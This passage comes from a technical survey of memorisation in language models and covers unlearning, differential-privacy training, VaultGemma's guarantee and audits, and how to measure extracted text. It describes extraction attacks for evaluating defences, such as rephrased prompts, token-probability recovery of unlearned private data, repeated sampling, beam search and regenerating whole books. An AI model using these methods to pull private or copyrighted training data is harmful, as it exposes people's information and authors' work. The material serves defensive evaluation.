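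A more radical approach is to move the model's wanted abilities into new weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate the outputs of another that had never seen the unwanted material. A few steps of fine-tuning restored the unwanted abilities, which shows that two models can give nearly the same answers and still store very different things. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate an unlearned one. It learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted abilities, and the unlearning was much harder to reverse. Because training a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, they also tried a less demanding version that adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and trains the copy to recover. They tested abilities and hazardous knowledge, but the result should carry over to memorised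 passages, since a new model cannot memorise a text that its teacher never outputs.

### Attackers who cannot change the weights

Relearning, pruning and reading internal states all need the weights or something close to them, so they do not test a claim that covers only chat users. Hu and colleagues asked the same questions before and after retraining, and they acknowledge that a prompt filter could therefore stop their attack.

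Unlearning that only suppresses a text may therefore be good enough for a closed model, if it withstands the attacks users can run. Rephrasing alone recovered 29% of the facts in Patil and colleagues' experiment. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearned material by up to 1,750%, though so large an increase implies that accuracy started near zero. Some programming interfaces also show customers token probabilities, and *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered unlearned private information from a model's raw scores for each token, with no retraining. Providers can prevent this attack by hiding the scores.

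Like chat training, unlearning may offer less protection if the provider sells fine-tuning. It also doesn't change copies of a published model that people have already downloaded, so anyone who kept the earlier version can still use it.

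## Training with differential privacy

For most memorisation defences, the only evidence is that the attacks people have tried did not work. Differential privacy comes with a mathematical proof that limits how much any one piece of training data can change the model, and therefore how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about that piece. The evaluator mainly needs to check what counts as one piece, how tight the limit is, and whether the developer met the proof's conditions.

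### The definition

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Suppose that two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models:

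P(the model trained on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the model trained on D′ is in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both were zero, the record would have no effect on the model.

To see why this covers unknown attacks, pick any attack and let S be all the models from which it would extract the record. The definition then becomes:

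P(extraction, if the record was in the data) ≤ e^ε × P(extraction, if it was not) + δ

The inequality holds for every S, so it holds for every attack, however much computing power the attacker has and even if they have the weights. Without the model, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a random six-digit recovery code. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the code can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

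The same reasoning limits membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 0.74% of the training records if ε is 2, and at most 5.5% if ε is 4. If ε is 10, they could in principle identify more than 99.99%. An attacker who tolerates more false positives can learn a fair amount even when ε is small. If half the records they test were in the training data, their guesses about which ones could be right up to 88% of the time at ε = 2.

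### Clipping and noise

The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which appeared earlier as an unproved baseline for image classifiers. Each update works as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, it computes the gradient, which is the change to the weights that would make the model fit that example better.
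3. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set length C down to that length. This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
5. It divides the result by the batch size B and updates the weights.

In symbols, with η for the learning rate, σ for the noise level and ξ for random numbers from a normal distribution:

new weights = old weights − η × (1/B) × [sum of clipped gradients + σ × C × ξ]

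Clipping ensures that one example, however unusual, can change the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Each update still leaks a little information, and accounting software adds up the leakage over all of training to get the final ε and δ.

The proof assumes a very well-informed attacker. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), which proposes a correction to the standard analysis, describes a game in which the attacker knows both datasets, the noise level and the sampling rate, sees an update, and has to work out which dataset produced it. Real attackers know much less, so real leakage may be well below the limit. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD protects the weights, which is more protection than a company needs if it only lets users see outputs. This objection is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download.

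The proof also holds only if the developer follows the procedure exactly. For example, the standard calculation assumes that each batch is drawn at random, so it would not apply if the developer shuffled the data once and worked through it in order. The proof also does not cover anything that happens outside the training loop.

### VaultGemma and repeated text

Google released VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. It trained the model from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13-trillion-token dataset it had used for Gemma 2. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

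Google formed these sequences after sampling and packing the documents. Packing can put several short documents into one sequence or split a long document across many, so the guarantee does not protect a whole book as a single unit, or a person whose details appear on several web pages. Sampling could also select the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, as it does copies of an article on different websites.

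VaultGemma's privacy guarantee already accounts for repeated use of the same sequence during training. The training processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset. The guarantee weakens only when the same text occurs in more than one sequence.

To find the guarantee for a text that occurs in k sequences, remove them one at a time. Each removal multiplies the limit by another e^ε and adds another δ:

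ε for k copies = k × ε

δ for k copies = δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With VaultGemma's figures, one copy gives a multiplier of about 7.4, while five copies give an ε of 10 and a multiplier of about 22,000. The table shows the highest chance of extraction that the guarantee allows for two kinds of text. The first is a six-digit code, which an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. The second is a long passage that a model would practically never produce without training on it, so only δ matters.

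| Copies | Total ε | Multiplier e^ε | Limit for the six-digit code | Limit for the long passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 140 million |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | none | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | none | 1 in 120 |
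| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | none | none |

These figures are upper bounds rather than predictions, and a calculation that used the details of DP-SGD might lower them. They show that the guarantee still protects long, unpredictable passages when they are repeated several times, but protects short secrets only when they are repeated a few times at most. They also show why deduplication and differential privacy work well together, because each copy a developer removes strengthens the guarantee for that text.

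VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee does not cover its tokenizer. Google reused the tokenizer from Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemini, and had built it without differential privacy. Jain and colleagues showed that a tokenizer's vocabulary can reveal which websites were in its training data.

### Two evaluations of VaultGemma

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages, sampled uniformly from each part of the training data, using the standard test of discoverable extraction. It found no exact or approximate matches. Every earlier Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation in the same test.

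Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, kept the 50-token prompts and targets but took them from a benchmark of 15,000 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. After they converted the text to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained. The first column of results below gives the share of passages that each model completed exactly, and the second also counts completions in which up to about 10% of the tokens differed. For the last column, each model had five tries with random sampling.

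| Model | Exact, one try | Near-verbatim, one try | Exact, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

Both results can be correct, because Google estimated how much of its training data the model reproduces overall, while Diwan and colleagues examined the text it is most likely to reproduce. Carlini and colleagues explained in 2022 that a uniform sample misses such text because highly repeated passages make up so little of a dataset that the sample may contain almost none of them.

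Even if a test finds no matches in a million passages, the true rate could be as high as about three in a million, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the model could complete around 390,000 of the roughly 130 billion 100-token passages in the whole dataset.

The 7.6% completion rate does not violate the guarantee either, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, because the guarantee covers one sequence and these passages were likely to be in many. VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the 14,460 passages. The guarantee would have allowed only about 120 completions on average if every passage had been unpredictable and none had been in more than ten training sequences. So most of the completed passages must have been in more than ten sequences or have been fairly easy to predict without seeing them. Both are plausible. The benchmark required at least five copies of each passage, and VaultGemma's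 dataset is much larger than the Pile.

Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page describes the model as trained with differential privacy "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". That description is broader than Google's proof and is accurate only if an "example" means a single 1,024-token sequence that has no copies.

### Memorised or merely predictable?

Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that any of the passages were in it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* counts a completed text as extracted only if someone shows that it was in the training data, so the 7.6% is strictly a completion rate rather than an extraction rate.

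Many of the passages were probably in the training data. In the rules for Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), for which the benchmark was made, the organisers warned entrants that many of the prompts could be found online. Text that appears at least five times in the Pile has probably been copied across the web too. VaultGemma's completion of a SHA-1 hash, an effectively random string of 40 characters, is especially strong evidence. Given the first half, the model supplied the second. No model could guess those characters, and under the privacy guarantee VaultGemma is very unlikely to have produced them unless the hash was in more than five training sequences.

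The organisers also chose passages that were easy to extract. According to Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, the organisers kept a passage only if GPT-Neo, a model trained on the Pile, could complete it from a longer prompt. This selects for memorised text, but also for text that any good model could predict, probably including licences and boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found many licences among the passages that OLMo-2, another one-billion-parameter model, could complete.

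*Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues, 2023) reports the best available control, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters that had not trained on the Pile. On the same benchmark, GPT-2 completed 1.9% of passages and a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 45%, though the GPT-Neo figure is inflated because GPT-Neo was used to select the passages.

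GPT-2 is an imperfect control for VaultGemma. Its own web data may contain some of the same passages, which would make the 1.9% baseline too high. But GPT-2 is also older and trained on far less text, so a modern model that had never seen the passages might complete more of them. GPT-2 completed about 6% of Carlini and colleagues' sample of repeated Pile text, which they chose differently.

The estimate of how much DP-SGD helped depends on the baseline, the share of passages a model could complete by prediction alone. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages and Gemma 2 completed 10.9%, a reduction of 30%. If 1.9% of the passages were predictable, the rates would be 5.7% and 9.0%, a reduction of 37%. If 6% were predictable, they would be 1.6% and 4.9%, a reduction of 67%. VaultGemma had a larger advantage with longer targets, which are harder to complete by prediction alone. At 75 tokens,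 it completed 4.3% and Gemma 2 completed 7.8%, a reduction of 45%. Part of the difference may be due to size, because this Gemma 2 model has about twice as many parameters. Llama 3.2 is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data.

Google could settle much of this by searching its training data for the 1,100 completed passages and counting the copies.

Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details 200 times, using common first names, and in two cases the output matched a real person. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. The evidence is weaker still because they combined only six prompt templates with ten names and always took the most probable output, so the 200 queries can have produced at most 60 different answers. An output that pairs a common name with a large employer will also sometimes match a real person by chance.

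### Auditing a private model

The proof gives an upper limit on ε. A privacy audit attacks the trained model to find a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the ε the developer claimed, there is an error in the code or the proof. If it is below the claimed ε, it gives a rough idea of how much the model leaks in practice.

Early audits required training many models, which is too expensive for large language models. Steinke and colleagues published a method in 2023 that needs only one, and Panda and colleagues applied it to language models:

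1. The auditor creates 1,000 canaries at random and puts half of them, also chosen at random, into the training data.
2. After training, the auditor measures how well the model predicts each canary.
3. The auditor guesses whether each canary was in the data, but only for the clearest cases, here 100 of them.
4. A statistical calculation turns the number of correct guesses into a lower limit on ε.

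If δ is negligible, the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. An auditor who gets 80 out of 100 guesses right can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 1.

The number of guesses limits what an audit can find. Even if all 100 guesses are correct, the method can only show that ε is at least 2.99, at the 99% confidence level. An audit of that size cannot expose a faulty implementation that claims an ε of 4, which would take about 250 guesses, all of them correct.

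Weak canaries make a model look safer than it is, as they do for classifiers. Developers have often used strings of random tokens as canaries. Panda and colleagues ended each canary with a token that appeared nowhere else in the training data, so the model could learn to predict it only from the canary. They first compared the two kinds on models fine-tuned without differential privacy. On one small Qwen model, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 49.6% of the new canaries that were in the data but only 4.2% of the random ones. They argue that Google's published tests of PaLM 2 and Gemini may have underestimated leakage because they used random canaries.

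They then audited GPT-2 models that they had fine-tuned with a proven ε of 4. On average across four set-ups, the new-token canaries gave a lower limit on ε of 0.97, and the random canaries gave 0.09. An auditor with only random canaries would have concluded that the models leaked almost nothing. The gap between 0.97 and 4 may mean that the proof overestimates the leakage in practice, or that a better attack exists.

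The method works poorly under the conditions of ordinary pretraining. The audit detected no leakage when the model saw each canary about once. It also detected none when training covered every token of the canary, as pretraining does, rather than only the last. A similar audit of VaultGemma, which saw each sequence about four times, could easily return a figure near zero regardless of the true leakage. Google's report on the model does not include such an audit.

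### The cost in quality and computing

Google estimates that training with differential privacy produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a similar-sized model from the same developer, and with GPT-2 from 2019. All scores are percentages. The first three rows come from *VaultGemma*. The last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had each model write encyclopedia articles and used software to check every claim.

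| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Accurate claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The last row is striking because the articles date from after 2020, so GPT-2 had not trained on them but VaultGemma probably had. VaultGemma was also less accurate than the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which trained on the same mixture of data.

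Factual knowledge suffers most because learning a fact and memorising a text both depend on repetition. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each one appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 900 times in total. The privacy guarantee would have allowed the model to learn a fact repeated that often, but the noise obscured it. This was a small experiment, and VaultGemma learned some facts at an ε of 2, so these thresholds will not carry over to larger models.

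The models also wrote false claims in place of what they had failed to learn. This would be a serious problem in the medical and legal settings where privacy matters most.

Private training also requires more computing power. The noise in each update does not grow with the batch, so developers use very large batches to reduce its effect. Each VaultGemma batch had about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, and Google trained the model on 2,048 of its own AI chips. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement adds that the noise makes training less stable.

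Fine-tuning with differential privacy takes less compute than pretraining with it, and a hospital or company can define the protected unit as everything about one patient or customer. However, the added privacy can cancel out the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on recent articles about AI, its accuracy on those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without differential privacy, but reached only 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. A company that privately fine-tunes a model pretrained without differential privacy can claim privacy for its own records, but the model may still reproduce whatever it memorised during pretraining.

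## Counting what was extracted

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same defended model and report very different levels of protection because they count extracted text differently. One might allow a single attempt at each text and count only exact copies, while the other allows a thousand attempts and also counts close copies. Either method can make a defence look more or less effective than it is.

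### One attempt or a thousand

Commercial models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different output each time. Suppose a model produces a certain text with probability p on each attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of getting the text at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 4,600 attempts |
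|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 4.5% |

Suppose a defence lowers p from 0.1 to 0.001 for every text. An evaluator who allows one attempt per text would report 99% protection. With 1,000 attempts the figure would be 37%, and with 4,600 it would be 1%. Each figure is correct only for the number of attempts used to measure it.

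Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model would produce under random sampling, because it gives the same output every time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* describes a passage that a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model failed to complete under greedy decoding. The first 36 tokens were right, but the correct 37th token was the model's second choice, and the output never returned to the original. Given the correct 37th token, the model's first choice would have been right for every later token. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

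A defence could therefore score perfectly under greedy decoding by changing very little. Suppose a model gives 49 tokens of a passage a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining one 0.6. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage. If a defence lowers the 0.6 to 0.4 and makes another token slightly more probable than the correct one, greedy decoding fails every time. But the probability of sampling the whole passage has fallen only from 37% to 24%, and an attacker who samples 20 times would still have a 99.6% chance of extracting it at least once.

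### Calculating the probability instead of sampling

Taking thousands of samples for each of thousands of texts would be very expensive. The method in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* calculates p directly. The evaluator runs the model once on the prompt followed by the true continuation, and reads off the probability of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. After adjusting these for the decoding rule, the evaluator multiplies them together to get p. The number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success q is then:

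n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of success and a small p, this is about 3/p. The researchers checked the calculation by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched it. The privacy-testing toolkit *PrivacyGuard* (2025) uses the method, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that do not have to generate text from left to right.

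The main experiments used 10,000 emails from the Enron dataset, which was in the models' training data. The decoding rule allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting for top-k sampling. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails' continuations, while the highest rate with unlimited attempts was 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

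The higher figures are upper bounds, and an evaluator should not quote them as memorisation rates. Under this rule, a text that needs any token outside the top 40 has a probability of exactly zero, and every other text will eventually appear with enough sampling. Cooper and colleagues found that about 10% of Wikipedia passages that were not in another model's training data also had a probability above zero under that model.

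Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. With the smaller Pythia model, an attacker using random sampling needed more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy extraction rate if an email counted as extracted at a 50% chance or higher, and more than 169 if extraction had to be nearly certain. A service that limits users to a few attempts may therefore leak less than a greedy test suggests.

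The choice of decoding method can reverse a comparison. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model leaked more than a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model under greedy decoding, but less at every query budget under random sampling. An evaluator who compared two defences with greedy decoding alone could similarly choose the worse one.

The calculation requires token probabilities, so someone who sees only a chat service's text still has to sample. The calculation also has to cover the whole defended system. For example, if the developer uses MemFree, a passage on MemFree's list has zero probability of being copied exactly, whatever probability the model assigns it.

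### Exact and near-verbatim copies

Even if the probability of an exact copy is zero, a model may still reproduce a page with one comma missing. Evaluators usually measure such differences with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They might count a 50-token output as near-verbatim if it is within five such edits of the original.

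The relevant probability is then the total for all versions within five edits, which are too many to calculate one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens in a 50-token passage. An evaluator can estimate the total by sampling, but this is slow. If the total is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-verbatim copy. Estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably takes around 100,000 samples.

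*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* introduced a much cheaper method. It adapts beam search as follows:

1. The software starts from the true opening of the passage and finds the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It extends each partial continuation with each of its 40 candidate tokens and updates the probabilities.
3. It keeps the 20 most probable continuations, discards the rest and repeats the process.
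4. At the last token it keeps all the candidates, up to 800.
5. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates that are within five edits of the original.

The total is a lower bound, because the search may have discarded some close copies. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 ordinary samples. It works because the tokens of a memorised text rank near the top of the model's predictions at almost every step. For a 50-token text to have a probability of at least 0.1%, its tokens must have an average probability of at least about 0.87, and at least 41 of them must be the model's top-ranked token.

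The researchers tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 passages from the Wikipedia articles in its training data. They counted a passage as extracted under random sampling if its probability was at least 0.1%.

| How the evaluator counts | Exact copies | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% under random sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

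For the same model, the highest figure is more than four times the lowest. Rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so looser matching does not explain the increase.

The effect was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 1,606 passages passed the 0.1% threshold only when the researchers accepted near-verbatim copies. Of these, 1,289 had no chance of appearing word for word. On average, the model produced a near-verbatim copy of a given passage in this group in about one attempt out of 12. Many of the differences were trivial, such as an extra space after a dash. A reader would not notice them and they would probably not matter to a court, but an exact-match test would classify the passage as safe.

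A lower bound can mislead an evaluator who uses it to compare a model before and after a defence. If the defence makes the search discard more of the close copies, the bound will fall further than the real probability. In the one passage for which the researchers show a direct comparison, the search captured 89% of the probability they estimated from 10,000 samples. An evaluator could make the same comparison for a few texts on the defended model.

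### Random passages and particular books

An average over random training passages is a poor guide to how much of any one work a model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers could extract only about 0.6% of randomly sampled Books3 passages from Llama 3.1 70B, but the same model had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

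To find this out, they took a 100-token passage from the start of each book, moved forward ten characters, took another, and continued to the end. This gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half when given the first. They then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one completion whose probability was above a chosen threshold.

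The table shows coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
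| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Results for most of the 200 books were similar to those for *Sandman Slim*, and most models had memorised little of most books. The researchers chose 100 of the books at random and the rest by hand, including popular titles they expected models to have memorised. The results therefore show how much memorisation can vary between books, but not how common heavy memorisation is across Books3.

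Prompt length affected some books far more than others. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The 50-token result alone might suggest that the model had memorized only a few famous passages.

The coverage test supplies the true text before every passage, so coverage doesn't show that an attacker could extract a book without already having most of it. The researchers therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", feeding the model's own output back in as the next prompt. They used beam search and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, the most extreme case they found, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

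If a defence lowers the extraction rate for random passages from 0.6% to 0.3%, it may have halved the leakage from every book, or it may have blocked scattered fragments of thousands of books and left *1984* as extractable as before. Testing only the most heavily memorised books could make a defence look weaker than it is, because a defence that fails on *Harry Potter* may still protect books the model saw only a few times.

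### Producing text the model never saw

All of these measures assume that a match is evidence of memorisation, but a model can also produce a training text for other reasons. Cooper and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, where they asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages that they had put in the prompt. It reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages that were not in that data, so the matches in this test were not evidence of memorisation.

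A more serious version of this problem arises when an attacker uses software to search for a prompt that produces a particular text. With enough freedom, the search may find a prompt that steers the model to the text whether or not the text was in the training data. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, tried to deal with this by limiting the length of the prompt. They defined an adversarial compression ratio:

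compression ratio = tokens in the target text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

In the basic version, a text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The idea is that a prompt shorter than the text cannot contain all the information in it, so the rest must come from the model. This test is weak because a language model has also learned general patterns of English, which it can use to fill in text that was not in its training data.

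Cooper and colleagues tested the measure on two sports quotations using a Llama 2 model. For Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing the shots you don't take, the search found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token text, a ratio of 1.21. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training, a ratio of 1.05. That prompt included several words from the remark itself.

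This is one example, and the researchers had to loosen the test to get it. Prompts that the original software marked as successful often failed to reproduce the text, so the researchers instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. Schwarzschild and colleagues also allow for a stricter threshold, such as the ratio that an ordinary file-compression program achieves on the same text, and a ratio of 1.05 might well fail it. Their own controls, on random strings and on news articles written after training, produced no false positives, but they ran these only on Pythia models, whereas their main results came from other models and famous quotations. The Brunson result shows that a ratio above 1 is not proof of memorisation, though it does not show that the measure is useless.

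### A threshold set by matched controls

Cooper and colleagues propose using matched controls, which are texts the model was not trained on, to decide how high a text must score to count as extracted. The controls should come from the same kind of source as the training texts and have the same length and format, and the evaluator should attack them in the same way. The model cannot have memorised the controls, so their scores show how well it can do by prediction alone.

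The researchers turn this comparison into a conformal test, a statistical method that uses only the ranking of the scores and makes no assumption about how they are distributed. For example, with 999 controls and an acceptable error rate of 1%:

1. The evaluator runs the attack on every control and ranks the scores from highest to lowest.
2. They multiply the error rate by the number of controls plus one, and round down: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.
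3. The tenth-highest control score becomes the threshold.
4. A training text counts as memorised only if its score is higher than the threshold. A tie is not enough.

This works because the score of a text the model never saw is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a combined ranking with the controls. It beats the tenth-highest control only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% chance.

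The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999, the lowest error rate an evaluator can guarantee is 0.1%. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. If the test is set to a 1% error rate, the true rate with one particular set of 999 would usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee also applies to each text separately, so an evaluator who tests 5,000 unseen texts at the 1% rate should expect about 50 false alarms. A text that does not pass may still be memorised, because the attack may have failed to extract it.

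Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding exactly reproduced the tokens that followed. When they required a match of only 10 tokens, the rate was 7.54% for the training text and 1.84% for the unseen text, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be attributed to prediction. When they required 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% reflects a single match, which was older text that the model had probably seen.

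The shorter match gives a rate ten times as high but is weaker evidence of memorisation. The researchers repeated the comparison using calculated probabilities and allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A 10-token continuation then needed a probability above 0.95 to count, because the model could predict some unseen continuations almost perfectly. A 50-token continuation needed a probability of only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers could count 1.06% of all the training passages as memorised with 10-token continuations and 2.64% with 50-token ones.

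Controls chosen as unseen text may not be entirely unseen, since a new Wikipedia article can contain old text and a new novel can quote an old poem. Twelve of the 5,000 controls turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. At the strictest error rate, removing these twelve raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%, because the threshold had depended on the single highest-scoring control. A careless choice of controls could therefore make a leaky model look safe. Controls that are harder to predict than the training texts set the threshold too low, which inflates the measured rate.

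### Controls for a defended model

False positives also distort measurements of protection. A perfect defence would remove all memorisation from OLMo 2 without affecting its ability to predict text. On the 10-token test, the rate for training text would then fall from 7.54% to about 1.84%, the control rate. An evaluator who ignored the controls would report 76% protection. Subtracting the control rate from both figures gives the correct answer of 100%.

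The threshold has to be derived from the defended model. Cooper and colleagues define it for one model, decoding rule and way of choosing prompts, so changing any of these requires a new threshold. In their tests, the threshold for one book was 10⁻²⁴ with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 10⁻³⁶ with the 8-billion-parameter version.

Suppose the threshold for counting a text as memorised is 10⁻⁵ for an undefended model, and a defence makes every text, seen or unseen, a thousand times less probable. A training text that scored 10⁻³ now scores 10⁻⁶, which is below the old threshold. But the controls' scores have fallen too, so the new threshold is 10⁻⁸, which the text exceeds by the same factor as before. The text is still memorised, but the defence has made it harder to extract, because an attacker now needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of success instead of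 three thousand.

If the evaluator adapts the attack to the defence, they need to run the adapted attack on the controls too. An attacker who tries 1,000 prompts per text and keeps the best result will get a higher score than one who tries a single prompt, even on unseen text, so each control needs the same 1,000 prompts. The same applies to extra samples, looser matching and any hints in the prompt. If the prompt for a training passage includes a plot summary, the prompt for a control needs an equally detailed one. The evaluator also needs to develop the attack on a separate set of texts, because if it is tuned only to the training texts, their scores are not comparable with the controls' scores.

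### Memorised, but practically impossible to extract

With good controls, the threshold can be so low that the result has no practical meaning for extraction. Cooper and colleagues compared four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. For each pair, they removed quotations of older text from the newer book and used its highest remaining score, rounded up, as the threshold. The method uses no random sample, so it does not guarantee an error rate, but it shows how high unseen prose by the same author can score.

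By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. The probability threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹. Extracting a text with that probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for 95% confidence, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

The researchers therefore argue that a text is "extractably memorised" only if its score passes the threshold and an attacker is nearly certain to extract it within a realistic number of attempts. If the attacker is allowed 100,000 attempts per passage and must have a 95% chance of success, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if near-verbatim copies count. Even this limit is generous, because it applies to each passage separately.

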